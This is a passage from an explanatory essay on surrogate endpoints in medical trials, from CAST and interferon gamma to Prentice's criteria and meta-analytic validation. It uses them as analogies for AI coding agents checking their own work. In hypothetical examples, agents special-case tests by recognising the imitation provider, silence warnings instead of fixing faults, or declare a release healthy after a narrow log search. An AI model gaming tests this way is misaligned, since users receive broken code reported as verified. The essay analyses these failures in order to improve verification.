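A surrogate can also fail to improve when the patient does. Chronic granulomatous disease is an inherited disorder in which white blood cells cannot kill certain bacteria and fungi, so patients, many of them children, get repeated serious infections. Researchers planned to test interferon gamma, which they expected to help the cells kill bacteria. At first, they intended to measure bacterial killing in the laboratory, because a trial that measured infections would take longer and require giving half of the children three placebo injections a week.

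The researchers worried that the laboratory measure might be misleading and decided to count infections after all. In the trial, 14 of the 63 patients on interferon had at least one serious infection, compared with 30 of the 65 on placebo, and the overall rate of serious infections fell by about 70%. Bacterial killing in the laboratory didn't detectably change. If the researchers had relied on that measure, as they first planned, they would probably have abandoned an effective treatment. Fleming suggested in his talk that the interferon might have increased killing too slightly to detect, or worked in another way, such as by helping cells take up antibiotics.

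A surrogate can also mislead when it is measured too early. DeMets's list of surrogate failures in *Role of Surrogate Outcome Measures in Clinical Trials* includes a trial of strict blood-sugar control in diabetes. Strict control at first increased the number of tiny bulges in patients' blood vessels, a sign of damage, but benefited patients in the long run.

### Four causal routes to failure

In 1996 the biostatisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets explained such failures by tracing the causal links between a disease, a treatment, a surrogate and the true outcome. A surrogate is most likely to work when the disease harms the patient only through the surrogate and the treatment also acts only through it. Fleming and DeMets described four ways these conditions can fail, each with a counterpart in the payment example.

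#### The surrogate is not on the path to the outcome

A pregnant woman with HIV is less likely to infect her baby if she has a high count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell. But the amount of virus in her blood determines both the cell count and the risk to the baby, so a drug that raised her cell count late in pregnancy without reducing the virus would leave the risk unchanged. Fleming and Powers make a similar point about prostate-specific antigen, a protein whose level in the blood tends to rise with the size of a prostate tumor. Measuring it can help a doctor detect the cancer or predict how the patient will fare, but the tumor causes the harm, so lowering the protein does not necessarily help the patient.

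An agent makes this mistake if it judges the payment repair by the number of duplicate-charge warnings in a log. The faulty code produces both the warnings and the double charges, so the two normally rise and fall together. But if the agent's change only disables the warnings, the warnings stop and customers still pay twice. The agent might trust the log too much as evidence of the repair because the log was a good way to find the fault.

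#### The surrogate is on only one of several paths

In a Swedish trial of whooping-cough vaccines, the less effective of two vaccines produced the stronger response on two leading antibody measurements. It reduced cases by 58%, and the other by 85%, relative to giving children no whooping-cough component. The more effective vaccine probably worked better because of two additional ingredients, which triggered immune responses that those measurements did not cover.

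In the payment service, a customer might pay twice because the code resends a request after a timeout, because two copies of the service both send it, or because the customer clicks the button twice. A test that forces a timeout covers only the first cause. Anthropic's agent made this mistake when it declared a release healthy after searching the logs for one error name. To avoid it, an agent can list the ways the user could still have the problem, then see which of them the check would detect. It can do this in advance with little effort, although it can list only the causes it thinks of.

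#### The treatment bypasses the surrogate

Interferon gamma illustrates this route, which leads to good work failing the test. Suppose the real provider ignores a retry with a repeated key, as the repair assumes, but the agent's imitation doesn't recognize keys and records two charges. The test then fails even though the repair is correct. The agent may discard the repair, or add code that satisfies the imitation but has no use in the live system. The scaled-down robot-vision test similarly misled its agent, because it was too insensitive to show that the method worked.

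#### The treatment has effects that the surrogate cannot show

Fleming and Powers place both CAST and torcetrapib in this category. In each case the surrogate improved as intended, but the drug caused harm through a different effect.

An agent can make a change that fixes the fault under test but damages something the test does not observe. Suppose the agent tries to prevent double charges by stopping the service from resending payments. In the agent's test, the first request reaches the imitation provider and only the reply is lost, so the provider records one charge and the test passes. But in the live system, some requests never reach the provider. Those payments used to succeed on the second attempt and now fail. More tests for double charges would not reveal this, because the harm is a missing charge. The agent would need to test ordinary payments over a bad connection, or compare the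 number of completed payments before and after the change.

### Using the routes

Real cases don't always fit one route. CAST may fit two. The drugs clearly had harmful effects beyond suppressing premature beats, but the trial could not show whether suppression alone would have helped. Premature beats may only be a sign of a damaged heart, in which case suppressing them would do nothing even with a harmless drug. Moricizine's long-term results showed no benefit from suppression, which is consistent with this explanation but can't prove it. Fluoride fits the second route because bone strength depends on more than density, though fluoride may also have weakened the bone's structure directly. Bevacizumab is hard to place because nobody established why delaying tumor growth failed to extend life.

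A surrogate on the main path can still mislead if nobody knows how large an effect is needed or how long it must last. Fleming and Powers give the example of two drugs that dissolve the clot blocking an artery during a heart attack. After 90 minutes, good blood flow was more common with the newer drug, reteplase (60% of patients), than with the older one, alteplase (45%). But in a trial of 15,000 patients, 30-day mortality was almost the same, at 7.43% with reteplase and 7.22% with alteplase. Researchers then looked again at the earlier measurements and found that alteplase had been ahead at 30 minutes (39% against 27%), so which drug seemed better depended on when they measured the flow. Similarly, an agent that tests the payment service with ten requests doesn't know whether the repair will hold up under ten thousand.

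The routes are more useful for finding a weakness in a check than for showing that it has none, which would require knowing every important path from the treatment to the outcome. Fleming called this "almost impossible" for a complex chronic disease. Programmers are better placed, because they can read the code and trace what a change affects. In the payment example, however, the agent can't read the code of the provider's system, so for that part it is in much the same position as the doctor.

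### How often surrogates mislead

CAST and torcetrapib are famous because they went badly, so they can't show how often surrogates fail. A fairer estimate needs a defined set of trials that includes little-known ones. One group of reviewers compiled such a set from cardiovascular research published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the *Lancet* and *JAMA* between 1990 and 2011. They screened 3,016 articles and found 220 trials with a surrogate as the primary endpoint. In 157 of these (71%), the treatment succeeded on the surrogate.

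The reviewers then looked for later trials that had tested the same treatments on clinical outcomes, and found them for only 59 of the 220 trials. Of the 44 positive surrogate results that were tested this way, the outcome trials confirmed 24 (55%) and contradicted 20. A sample of 37 surrogate trials from six other journals gave consistent findings.

That is a poor record, but the 20 contradicted treatments were not necessarily harmful. The contradictions include any outcome trial that failed to show a benefit, and the reviewers' summary figures don't separate useless treatments from harmful ones. The 55% figure is also not a reliable estimate for the treatments that nobody followed up. By subtraction, the reviewers found no outcome trial for 113 of the 157 positive surrogate trials. Researchers may have skipped the outcome trial because the surrogate was already well established, as some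 are, which would make the untested treatments better than average. They may also have lost interest in treatments that looked weak.

Other evidence suggests that surrogates make treatments look better than they are. *Trends in Utilization of Surrogate Endpoints in Contemporary Cardiovascular Clinical Trials* (Patel, Vaduganathan and colleagues) examined 1,224 trials and found that the odds of a positive result were 1.56 times as high when the endpoint was a surrogate. This alone doesn't show that the surrogates were wrong, because researchers choose them partly for their sensitivity to treatment. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* covers medicine more widely and reports a more direct comparison, in which trials with a surrogate as their main outcome overstated the health benefit by more than 40%.

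Cardiologists kept using surrogates regularly after CAST, as the 220 trials in three journals show, although a historical table from the National Academies states that within a few years they rarely used them and relied on large outcome trials instead. DeMets considers surrogates important in early trials, where researchers are deciding what to study next, but calls their record in the large trials that decide whether a treatment works "very mixed".

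The 55% figure can't be used to estimate how often an agent's passing test is right, because cholesterol levels and unit tests fail for different reasons, and the treatments in the review had already survived years of laboratory work and early trials. The problem of missing follow-up does apply to agents. If a user never runs the agent's work in real conditions, or runs it and never reports the result, the false pass goes unrecorded and the apparent success rate of the agent's tests stays high.

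The reviewers concluded that surrogate trials in cardiology may be better at ruling out a benefit than at establishing one. They found only three cases in which a treatment failed on the surrogate and later helped patients. For an agent, this would mean that a failed stand-in check deserves more weight than a passed one. But the evidence is weaker than it seems, because few sponsors pay for an outcome trial after a treatment fails on the surrogate. Most mistakes like the one the interferon researchers narrowly avoided would therefore never be discovered.

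## What a surrogate must satisfy within a single trial

It is hard to rule out the causal routes to failure without knowing how a disease and its treatment work. Statisticians have therefore looked for conditions that researchers can check with data from a single trial that measured both the surrogate and the true outcome. They often write *Z* for the treatment a patient received, *S* for the surrogate and *T* for the true outcome.

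### Why correlation is not enough

An obvious condition is that *S* and *T* should be closely correlated, so that patients who do well on one tend to do well on the other. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules*, use a simple model to show how badly this can mislead. Half of the patients receive the treatment (*Z* = 1) and half don't (*Z* = 0). Half have some favorable characteristic, such as good general health, before the trial starts (*X* = 1) and half don't (*X* = 0). Higher values of *S* and *T* are better, and *e*₁ and *e*₂ are random variation with a variance of 1:

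- *S* = *Z* + α*X* + *e*₁
- *T* = −*Z* + α*X* + *e*₂

The treatment raises *S* by one unit and lowers *T* by one unit in every patient. But good health raises both by α, and the correlation between them is (α² − 1)/(α² + 5), which is 0.94 when α is 10. A doctor could use *S* to predict quite accurately which patients will do well, but choosing the treatment because it raises *S* would still harm every patient.

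Health is a confounder here, meaning it affects both measurements and so makes them rise and fall together. In *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) describe another reason why a treatment can improve a well-correlated surrogate without improving survival as expected: doctors may act on the surrogate. If a breast tumor hasn't disappeared after the first course of drugs, they may give stronger treatment after surgery, and patients who started on the less effective drug may then live just as long.

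### Prentice's definition and conditions

*Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) proposed a stricter standard. *S* is a surrogate for *T* if a valid test of the hypothesis that the treatment has no effect on *S* is also a valid test of the hypothesis that it has no effect on *T*. The definition covers only whether the treatment has an effect, not how large it is, and applies only to the treatments under comparison.

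Prentice proposed conditions for checking whether a surrogate meets the definition. *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) lists them as four. Here *f*(*T* | *Z*) means the distribution of *T* among patients who received a given treatment.

- The treatment affects the surrogate: *f*(*S* | *Z*) ≠ *f*(*S*).
- The treatment affects the true outcome: *f*(*T* | *Z*) ≠ *f*(*T*).
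- The surrogate is associated with the true outcome: *f*(*T* | *S*) ≠ *f*(*T*).
- The true outcome is independent of the treatment, given the surrogate: *f*(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = *f*(*T* | *S*).

The last of these, conditional independence, is the hardest to satisfy. It means that once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate result, also knowing which treatment the patient received does not help predict the true outcome.

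The reasoning is easiest to follow when *S* and *T* each have two values, such as improved or not and alive or dead. Under conditional independence, the treatment's effect on survival is then a simple product:

effect of *Z* on *T* = (effect of *Z* on *S*) × (survival rate if *S* improved − survival rate if it didn't)

Suppose the surrogate improves in 40% of control patients and 80% of treated patients. If 90% of patients with an improved surrogate survive and 70% of the others do, regardless of treatment, then the treatment raises survival by 0.4 × 0.2, or 8 percentage points. As long as the surrogate is associated with survival, this product is zero only if the treatment has no effect on the surrogate, so a test for an effect on the surrogate is also a test for an effect on survival.

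This guarantee no longer holds when the surrogate has more than two levels. In an artificial example from Buyse and Molenberghs, the risk of a bad outcome is 20%, 50% or 80% depending on which of three levels the surrogate reaches, and treatment has no other effect on the risk. Of 500 untreated patients, 50 are at the lowest-risk level, 300 at the middle level and 150 at the highest. Of 500 treated patients, the numbers are 150, 100 and 250. Treatment changes the surrogate, but 280 patients in each group have a bad outcome because treatment moves some patients to lower risk and others to higher risk.

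Prentice knew about such cases and excluded them because he thought effects would rarely cancel exactly. Berger (2004), in *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?*, objects that researchers who use a surrogate need to reason from *S* to *T*, while conditional independence guarantees only that a treatment with an effect on *T* also has one on *S*. Even if exact cancellation is rare, partial cancellation would be enough for a treatment to change the surrogate greatly and produce only a trivial benefit.

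Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding surrogates that met his standard. He discusses a study of whether a diagnosis of advanced breast cancer could replace death from breast cancer as the outcome in screening trials. The definition of "advanced" would have to be broad enough that women without the diagnosis had almost no risk of dying from the disease, but narrow enough that screening made no difference to the risk among women with the diagnosis. Broadening the definition makes the first requirement easier to meet and the second harder. He also cites a large prevention trial in which the intervention group improved their blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking habits, but deaths from heart disease did not fall as expected. He suggests that the benefit may take a long time to appear and may never fully make up for earlier damage.

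### How much of the effect the surrogate explains

Buyse and Molenberghs apply the conditions to a trial of interferon alpha for age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease that gradually takes away sight. The drug turned out to be harmful. Doctors measured vision by how many lines of an eye chart a patient could read. The true outcome was a loss of at least three lines after a year, and the candidate surrogate was a loss of at least two lines after six months.

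| | Placebo | Interferon alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Early loss (surrogate) | 38 of 103 (37%) | 47 of 87 (54%) |
| Loss at one year (true outcome) | 39 of 103 (38%) | 47 of 87 (54%) |
| Loss at one year among patients with early loss | 30 of 38 (79%) | 38 of 47 (81%) |
| Loss at one year among patients without early loss | 9 of 65 (14%) | 9 of 40 (23%) |

The drug significantly affected both measurements, and early loss strongly predicted later loss. If conditional independence holds, the two percentages in each of the last two rows should match. They are close among patients with early loss but further apart among the others. After adjusting for early loss, the odds of losing sight by one year were 1.44 times as high with the drug, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.34).

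That result does not establish conditional independence. A small trial often fails to detect a real difference, so researchers can use the condition to reject a bad surrogate but not to confirm a good one. In 1992 Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin proposed estimating the proportion of the treatment effect that the surrogate explains:

PE = (β − β*ₛ*) / β = 1 − β*ₛ* / β

Here β is the treatment's effect on the true outcome, and βₛ is the effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate. If no effect remains, PE is 1. Freedman and his co-authors suggested accepting a surrogate if the lower end of the confidence interval for PE exceeded a threshold such as 0.5 or 0.75.

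In the eye trial, before the adjustment, the odds of losing sight by one year were 1.93 times as high with the drug. Effects here are logarithms of odds ratios, so β is 0.66. After the adjustment, β*ₛ* is 0.36, which gives a PE of 0.45. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.30 to 4.35, so the surrogate might explain none of the effect or all of it. Buyse and Molenberghs calculate that with ten times as many patients and the same percentages, the interval would still run from 0.22 to 0.75.

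The interval is wide because PE divides by the treatment's effect on the true outcome, which a trial usually measures imprecisely. According to Freedman and his co-authors, that effect has to exceed four standard errors for a reasonable estimate of PE, about twice what statistical significance requires. Researchers with such strong evidence about the true outcome have little need for a surrogate.

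PE is also not really a proportion. It exceeds 1 if adjusting for the surrogate reverses the direction of the treatment effect, and it is negative if the adjustment makes the effect larger. Buyse and Molenberghs recommend instead reporting both the association between *S* and *T* among patients on the same treatment and the size of the treatment's effect on *T* relative to its effect on *S*. A surrogate can do well on one of these and badly on the other. Estimating the relative effect well usually requires data from several trials.

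### The surrogate paradox

A negative PE can be a sign of the "surrogate paradox", which is a worse problem than an imprecise estimate. *Criteria for surrogate end points* uses this term for cases where a treatment has a positive effect on the surrogate but a negative effect on the true outcome, even though the surrogate itself has a positive effect on that outcome. The following figures show how many patients survived in an invented trial with 100 patients in each group.

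| | Control | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate improved | 36 of 40 (90%) | 60 of 80 (75%) |
| Surrogate did not improve | 42 of 60 (70%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| All patients | 78 of 100 (78%) | 71 of 100 (71%) |

The treatment doubles the number of patients whose surrogate improves, from 40 to 80. In both groups, the survival rate is 20 percentage points higher among patients whose surrogate improves than among those whose surrogate doesn't. Yet the treatment lowers overall survival from 78% to 71%.

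As in the product formula, moving 40 more patients in every 100 into the improved group would by itself raise survival by 8 points. But at either level of the surrogate, survival is 15 points lower with the treatment, so the net change is 8 − 15 = −7 points. In percentage points, β is −7 and βₛ is −15, so PE is 1 − 15/7, or about −1.1. Researchers who measured only the surrogate would see the improvement from 40 to 80 but miss the 15-point loss. The antiarrhythmic drugs in CAST showed a similar pattern.

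*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the paradox:

- Patients with higher values of the surrogate do at least as well on the true outcome.
- The treatment shifts the whole distribution of the surrogate upward, so that at every threshold at least as many treated patients exceed it.
- Among patients with the same surrogate value, those who received the treatment do at least as well as those who didn't.

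The invented trial meets the first two conditions and fails the last. Researchers could tolerate a violation of conditional independence in the opposite direction, where treated patients do better than their surrogate results predict. They would then underestimate the benefit but would not mistake harm for benefit.

Checking that treated patients do at least as well requires data on the true outcome, which researchers who rely on a surrogate don't have. Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, argue that it hardly matters whether such conditions held in the completed trial, because that trial measured both endpoints and researchers can see whether the paradox occurred. The risk is in the next trial, where a new drug or a different group of patients may change the relationship between the surrogate and the true outcome.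 They add that the paradox can occur whichever method researchers used to validate the surrogate.

A treatment that helps on average may still harm some patients whose surrogates improve. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) cites work that calculates upper and lower limits on how many patients this could affect.

### Comparing groups formed after treatment

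The 15-point loss in the invented trial may partly reflect differences between the patients being compared, rather than a harmful side effect alone. Random assignment makes the full treated and control groups comparable, but not the 20 treated patients and 60 controls who failed to improve. Those 20 didn't improve even though most treated patients did, so they may have been sicker from the start. This problem affects every comparison at a fixed value of the surrogate, including the one in Prentice's conditional independence, but it doesn't affect the overall fall in survival from 78% to 71%.

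In 2002 the statisticians Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed grouping together patients who have the same pair of potential surrogate results, *S*(1) with the treatment and *S*(0) without it. Researchers would compare treated and untreated patients within each group. The treatment can't change which pair a patient has, so the pair works like a characteristic recorded before the trial, as *Hard, harder, hardest* explains, and the comparison within each group is still randomized.

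In this approach, *S* is a principal surrogate if the treatment has no average effect on the true outcome among patients whose surrogate it would not change. In *Evaluating Causal Effect Predictiveness of Candidate Surrogate Endpoints*, Gilbert and Hudgens also require that a large enough change in the surrogate always come with an effect on the true outcome. Without this second requirement, a surrogate could qualify even if changing it did nothing for patients.

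Researchers see only one of the two results for each patient. Gilbert and Hudgens consider HIV vaccine trials, where people who receive a placebo have almost no immune response to HIV. In one trial, 44 of 47 placebo recipients had antibody levels too low to measure. Researchers can therefore infer how vaccine recipients would have responded to a placebo, but they still need to know how strongly each placebo recipient would have responded to the vaccine.

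Gilbert and Hudgens suggest predicting this from another measurement, such as the person's response to an unrelated vaccine. In a study of 75 people who received hepatitis A and B vaccines together, the two antibody levels had a correlation of 0.85. Using such a prediction requires several assumptions:

- One person's vaccination doesn't affect another person's outcome, which is doubtful for an infectious disease.
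- Nobody's infection status at the time of the immune measurement depends on whether they received the vaccine.
- The other measurement carries no information about infection risk beyond what it reveals about the response to the HIV vaccine.

Researchers can test the assumption about infection risk among vaccinated people but not among placebo recipients, because nobody has seen how they would respond to the vaccine. Principal surrogacy addresses a better causal question than Prentice's conditions do, but the answer depends on assumptions that the trial can't fully check. Gilbert and Hudgens caution that the results apply only to the same or a similar setting.

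### Conditional independence and an agent's check

For an agent, *Z* can stand for how it produced the work, *S* for whether the work passed its check, and *T* for whether the work is right. Conditional independence means that once the work has passed its check, knowing how the agent produced it doesn't change the odds that it is right.

In the payment example, one agent might make a real repair by making every retry carry the original request's key. Another might special-case the test by adding code that recognizes the imitation provider's address and never sends it a second request. Both pass, but the special-cased code still charges real customers twice. Suppose that 90 of 100 passes by real repair are right, compared with 10 of 100 passes by special-casing. The odds that a pass is right are then 9 to 1 for real repairs and 1 to 9 for special-casing, so conditional independence fails.

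The failure matters even to a user who never learns how the agent did the work. With those invented numbers, a pass on the same test is right 86% of the time if 5% of passes come from special-casing, and 50% of the time if half of them do. A developer who measures how reliable passes are with one model or set of instructions therefore can't assume that the result will hold for another. Reliability can also vary when agents don't cheat. A repair based on the provider's documentation may be more reliable than one based on a guess about how the provider behaves, though both pass the same test.

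*SWE-Proof* (2026) provides some evidence that how agents work matters. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with hidden tests. For each patch (proposed code change) that passed all the tests, an auditor tried to write a new test that the patch would fail but the human developers' solution would pass. The auditor succeeded for 26.8% of these patches.

In other runs, agents first wrote a specification of what the code should do. The audit lowered their success rate by 27.0 percentage points when the specification was structured but informal, and by 0.1 points when it was in a formal language that supports machine-checked proofs. Passing the same tests was thus much better evidence of correct work when the specification was formal. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how the code was produced, because a proof can itself screen out bad patches. The tests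 also came from the benchmark rather than from the agents.

A direct test would need to record, for many pieces of work, how the agent produced each one, whether it passed the agent's check, and whether it was right. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* shows how to collect the last two facts. Language models read the record of each run, find the point at which the agent first had a complete solution, and classify the result of the agent's own check. The researchers then replay the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment and run the official grader.

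Reviewers could read the code and label each solution as a general repair or a special case, without knowing the grader's verdict. Researchers can't easily assign an agent to special-case, but they can randomize whether it sees the tests while it works, which should change how often it special-cases. They should also compare runs on the same task, because hard tasks may produce both more special-casing and more honest mistakes. Developers who want to change the odds need to know why they differ, though a user deciding whether to trust a pass needs to know only that they do.

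Deciding whether the work was right may be the hardest part. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an audit of 877 patches that had passed the usual tests. Running all of the developers' available tests showed that 68 were wrong. Automatically generated tests found suspicious differences from the human solution in 260 patches, 215 of which the developers' tests had missed. When people examined 77 of the suspicious patches, they judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and could not decide about the other 51.

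The study would also have to be large. If one method's passes are right 90% of the time and another's are right 80% of the time, researchers need about 200 passes from each method for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If both are right 90% of the time, researchers need more than 600 passes from each for the same chance of showing that the methods are practically equivalent, meaning that they differ by less than five percentage points.

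## Whether a surrogate predicts effects across many trials

A single trial, however large, provides only one comparison between a treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the true outcome. If a drug halves the rate of tumor growth and cuts deaths by a quarter, the trial can't show whether other drugs that halve tumor growth would reduce deaths by as much. Statisticians therefore treat each trial as one data point and check whether the trials with larger effects on the surrogate also had larger effects on the true outcome.

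### The two-stage method

Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, set out a method with two stages. In the first, researchers take each trial *i* and estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate, αᵢ, and its effect on the true outcome, βᵢ. In the second, they fit a line through these pairs. If a new trial measures only the surrogate and finds an effect α₀, the line predicts the effect on the true outcome:

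predicted β₀ = mean(β) + [cov(α, β) / var(α)] × (α₀ − mean(α))

The means, variances and covariance describe how the effects vary from trial to trial. The same quantities show how good the prediction is likely to be:

*R*²(trial) = cov(α, β)² / [var(α) × var(β)]

The trial-level *R*² is the share of the variation in treatment effects on the true outcome that is explained by treatment effects on the surrogate. A value of 1 means the prediction is exact, and 0 means the surrogate is no help. The method also gives an individual-level *R*², the squared correlation between the surrogate and the true outcome among patients after removing differences due to the treatment and the trial.

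Alonso and Molenberghs (2008), in *Surrogate end points*, explain that a doctor who sees a patient's tumor shrink needs the individual-level figure to predict how long that patient will live, while a researcher needs the trial-level figure to judge whether a new drug extends life.

Unlike Prentice's conditions, this method doesn't require the treatment to have a significant effect on anything. But it needs enough trials, with effects that vary across them. In simulations with ten small trials whose effects varied little, the software for fitting the full model found a solution only 44% of the time, compared with 98% for 50 trials.

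Buyse and colleagues tried the method on four trials of chemotherapy for advanced ovarian cancer, with 1,194 patients. The surrogate was the time until the cancer progressed or killed the patient, and the true outcome was survival. Four trials are too few to fit a line, so they split the two larger ones into their treatment centers, which gave 50 units. The trial-level *R*² was 0.94 and the individual-level *R*² was 0.89. They then used the two larger trials to predict the result of a smaller one, in which the treatment had lengthened the time to progression by about 28%. The predicted gain in survival was about 19% and the observed gain was about 15%, both with wide margins of error.

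When trials are split into centers, a center with a dozen patients gives a poor estimate of either effect. Because both estimates come from the same patients, chance also tends to push them in the same direction. A model that accounts for these errors gave a similar *R*² of 0.95, but with a standard error of 0.10 instead of 0.02.

The single-trial analysis of interferon alpha for macular degeneration had left open whether vision at six months could stand in for vision at one year. Buyse and colleagues also applied the method to this question, using data from 36 centers, and found a trial-level *R*² of 0.69 and an individual-level *R*² of 0.48. They concluded that six-month vision was not a reliable surrogate.

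### How large an effect is large enough

The **surrogate threshold effect** is the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a benefit on the true outcome. Researchers use it because even a high *R*² doesn't show how much a new drug must improve the surrogate before they can expect it to help patients. To find the threshold, they draw 95% prediction limits around the fitted line, which mark the range where the true-outcome effect of a new trial should fall. The threshold is the point at which even the less favorable limit shows some benefit. When the relation is weak, the limits are wide, so a drug must improve the surrogate more to reach the threshold.

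Trials of additional treatment for men whose prostate cancer has not yet spread take more than a decade to show an effect on survival. Xie, Regan and colleagues (2017), in *Metastasis-Free Survival Is a Strong Surrogate of Overall Survival*, tested a surrogate for these trials. They used metastasis-free survival, the time until the cancer spreads to distant parts of the body or the patient dies of any cause. The researchers set a pass mark of 0.7 for *R*² before the analysis, and the surrogate passed with a trial-level *R*² of 0.92 across 12,712 patients in 19 trials.

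The two measures agree partly because both count a death as an event. But when the researchers stopped counting deaths from causes other than prostate cancer, *R*² was still 0.89. The evidence is weaker for surgery, because 90% of the patients were in radiation trials.

The threshold was a hazard ratio of 0.88, so a drug had to reduce the rate of metastasis or death by at least 12%. Disease-free survival, which also counts cancer that returns near its original site, had an *R*² of 0.73 and a much higher threshold of 33%. The researchers suggest that some of these local recurrences grow slowly or respond to further treatment, so preventing them does less to extend life.

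A trial predicts a significant survival benefit only if its whole confidence interval clears the threshold, and this requirement reduces the time the surrogate saves. For a drug with a hazard ratio of 0.6 on metastasis-free survival, Xie and colleagues calculate that a trial with 1,000 patients would take 7.7 years using the surrogate and 8.8 years measuring survival itself. For drugs with smaller effects, measuring survival directly would be quicker.

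### A surrogate that failed

Some patients with operable breast cancer receive drugs before surgery. They have a complete pathological response if a pathologist finds no remaining invasive cancer in the tissue removed during surgery. A 2022 review by Buyse and colleagues discusses a meta-analysis in which patients with a complete response relapsed or died at less than half the rate of the others. But drugs that produced more complete responses did not predictably reduce relapses and deaths.

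| | Metastasis-free survival | Complete pathological response |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | Localized prostate cancer | Operable breast cancer |
| Outcome to predict | Overall survival | Event-free survival |
| Data | 19 trials, 12,712 patients | 12 trials, 11,955 patients |
| Link among patients | Rank correlation 0.91 | Hazard ratio 0.44 |
| Trial-level *R*² (95% interval) | 0.92 (0.81 to 0.95) | 0.03 (0.00 to 0.25) |

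A researcher who looked only at the link among patients would probably have accepted both surrogates. According to the review, confounding, stronger treatment after surgery, or other effects of the drugs on survival could explain the discrepancy.

Critics of the meta-analysis objected that it had only 12 trials, which compared very different treatments and mixed several types of breast cancer. Later studies make this objection less convincing. *Evaluation of pathological complete response as surrogate endpoint* (Conforti, Pala and colleagues, 2021) also found that complete response failed as a surrogate at the trial level, for both disease-free and overall survival. The ASCO Post's *Pathologic Complete Response as Surrogate for Event-Free and Overall Survival* reports that complete response was still a weak surrogate in an analysis restricted to one type, HER2-positive cancer, and to drugs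 that target it.

The FDA accepts complete response as a basis for accelerated approval but requires evidence of long-term benefit for full approval. This compromise is reasonable only if companies complete the later trials.

### Validation can expire

A surrogate validated in one set of trials may not stay valid. In advanced colorectal cancer, progression-free survival had a trial-level *R*² of 0.98 in 10 trials from a time when patients had few other drugs to try after progression. In a more recent set of 22 trials, it was 0.46. Buyse and colleagues suggest that the growing number of later treatments weakened the relation, because how long a patient lives now depends more on what happens after progression.

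The prostate researchers checked for the same problem in *Validation of metastasis-free survival as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival* (Xie, Ravi and colleagues, 2024), which analyzed 14 trials with 15,164 patients, most of them treated after 2004, when better drugs for metastatic disease were becoming available. Median survival after metastasis had risen from 1.9 to 3.1 years. *R*² was 0.83, which still met the threshold, but a drug now had to reduce the rate of metastasis or death by 19%, up from 12%, to predict a survival benefit.

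Validating one surrogate doesn't validate similar ones either. Xie, Regan and colleagues report in *Event-free survival, a prostate-specific antigen-based composite end point* that a measure for the same disease, which counted rises in prostate-specific antigen, failed as a surrogate among men treated with radiation.

Stuart Baker, a statistician at the US National Cancer Institute, proposed five criteria that combine the fitted relation with judgments about the next trial. The line he fits passes through zero, so it predicts no effect on the true outcome for a treatment that has no effect on the surrogate.

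1. **The extra sample size is acceptable.** Predicting an effect is less precise than measuring it, so a trial that relies on the surrogate needs more patients. In Baker's invented example, it needs 1.61 times as many.
2. **The predictions are far enough apart.** Across the range of past trials, the predicted benefit must change by more than the width of the prediction band. Otherwise the surrogate can't distinguish the best treatment from the worst.
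3. **The new treatment works by a similar biological mechanism** to the treatments in the past trials.
4. **Patients receive similar treatment afterwards**, once doctors have seen the surrogate result.
5. **There is little risk of serious harm later**, after the trial has measured the surrogate and stopped.

Only the first two can be calculated from past trials. Torcetrapib might have failed the third, since it affected blood pressure in a way statins did not, and the colorectal surrogate weakened because the fourth no longer held. The fifth is especially hard to check because a trial that stops early can't detect late harm, so researchers have to judge the risk from what they know about the drug. Baker allows looser standards for exploratory studies that won't change how doctors treat patients.

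### From drugs to language-model products

Companies that build products on language models face a similar choice when they change a product's instructions. They can score the new version offline on a fixed set of tasks, which is fast, or release it to a random half of users and compare results, which is slow but measures what the company cares about. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies the trial-level method here, treating each change to the product as one trial. The surrogate effect is the change in the offline score, and the true effect is the change in a user outcome, such as how often a support agent resolves a customer's problem without a repeat contact.

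Schultzberg uses two artificial examples to prove that single-trial and cross-trial surrogacy are logically independent. In the first, every change raises the offline score by 1 or 2 points, and within each change the user outcome depends only on the score, so Prentice's conditional independence holds. But the direction of that dependence varies between changes. The outcome is equally likely to rise or fall by 1 however much the score rises, so the score is useless for deciding which changes to release.

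In the second example, each change has the same effect on the score as on the outcome, so the score perfectly predicts the average effect. But each measurement also has its own random noise, so one person's score only roughly indicates what the change did. Knowing which version that person used still helps predict the outcome, which means conditional independence fails in every trial. Together, the two examples show that the single-trial test can accept a worthless surrogate or reject an excellent one.

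#### Noise hides a good surrogate

A team never sees the true effects, only estimates from a limited number of tasks and users. In Schultzberg's main example, the true *R*² is 0.6. The true effects on the offline score have a variance of 4 and the measurement noise adds 1, so 4/5 or 0.8 of the observed variation is real. For the user outcome, noise and real variation are equal, so the proportion is 0.5. The *R*² that the team would observe is

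0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

A team that trusted this figure might abandon a useful test. If the team knows how noisy each measurement is, it can subtract the noise from the observed variances and estimate the true relation. In simulations with 200 past changes, a true *R*² of 0.5, and noise as large as the real variation, the corrected estimates were only 0.03 too high on average, but a typical estimate was off by about 0.17.

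The correction assumes that errors in the two measurements are unrelated, which may be false if a team calculates both from the same user sessions. When the errors had a correlation of 0.3, the corrected estimate was 0.86, although the true value was 0.6.

#### A biased judge can reverse the result

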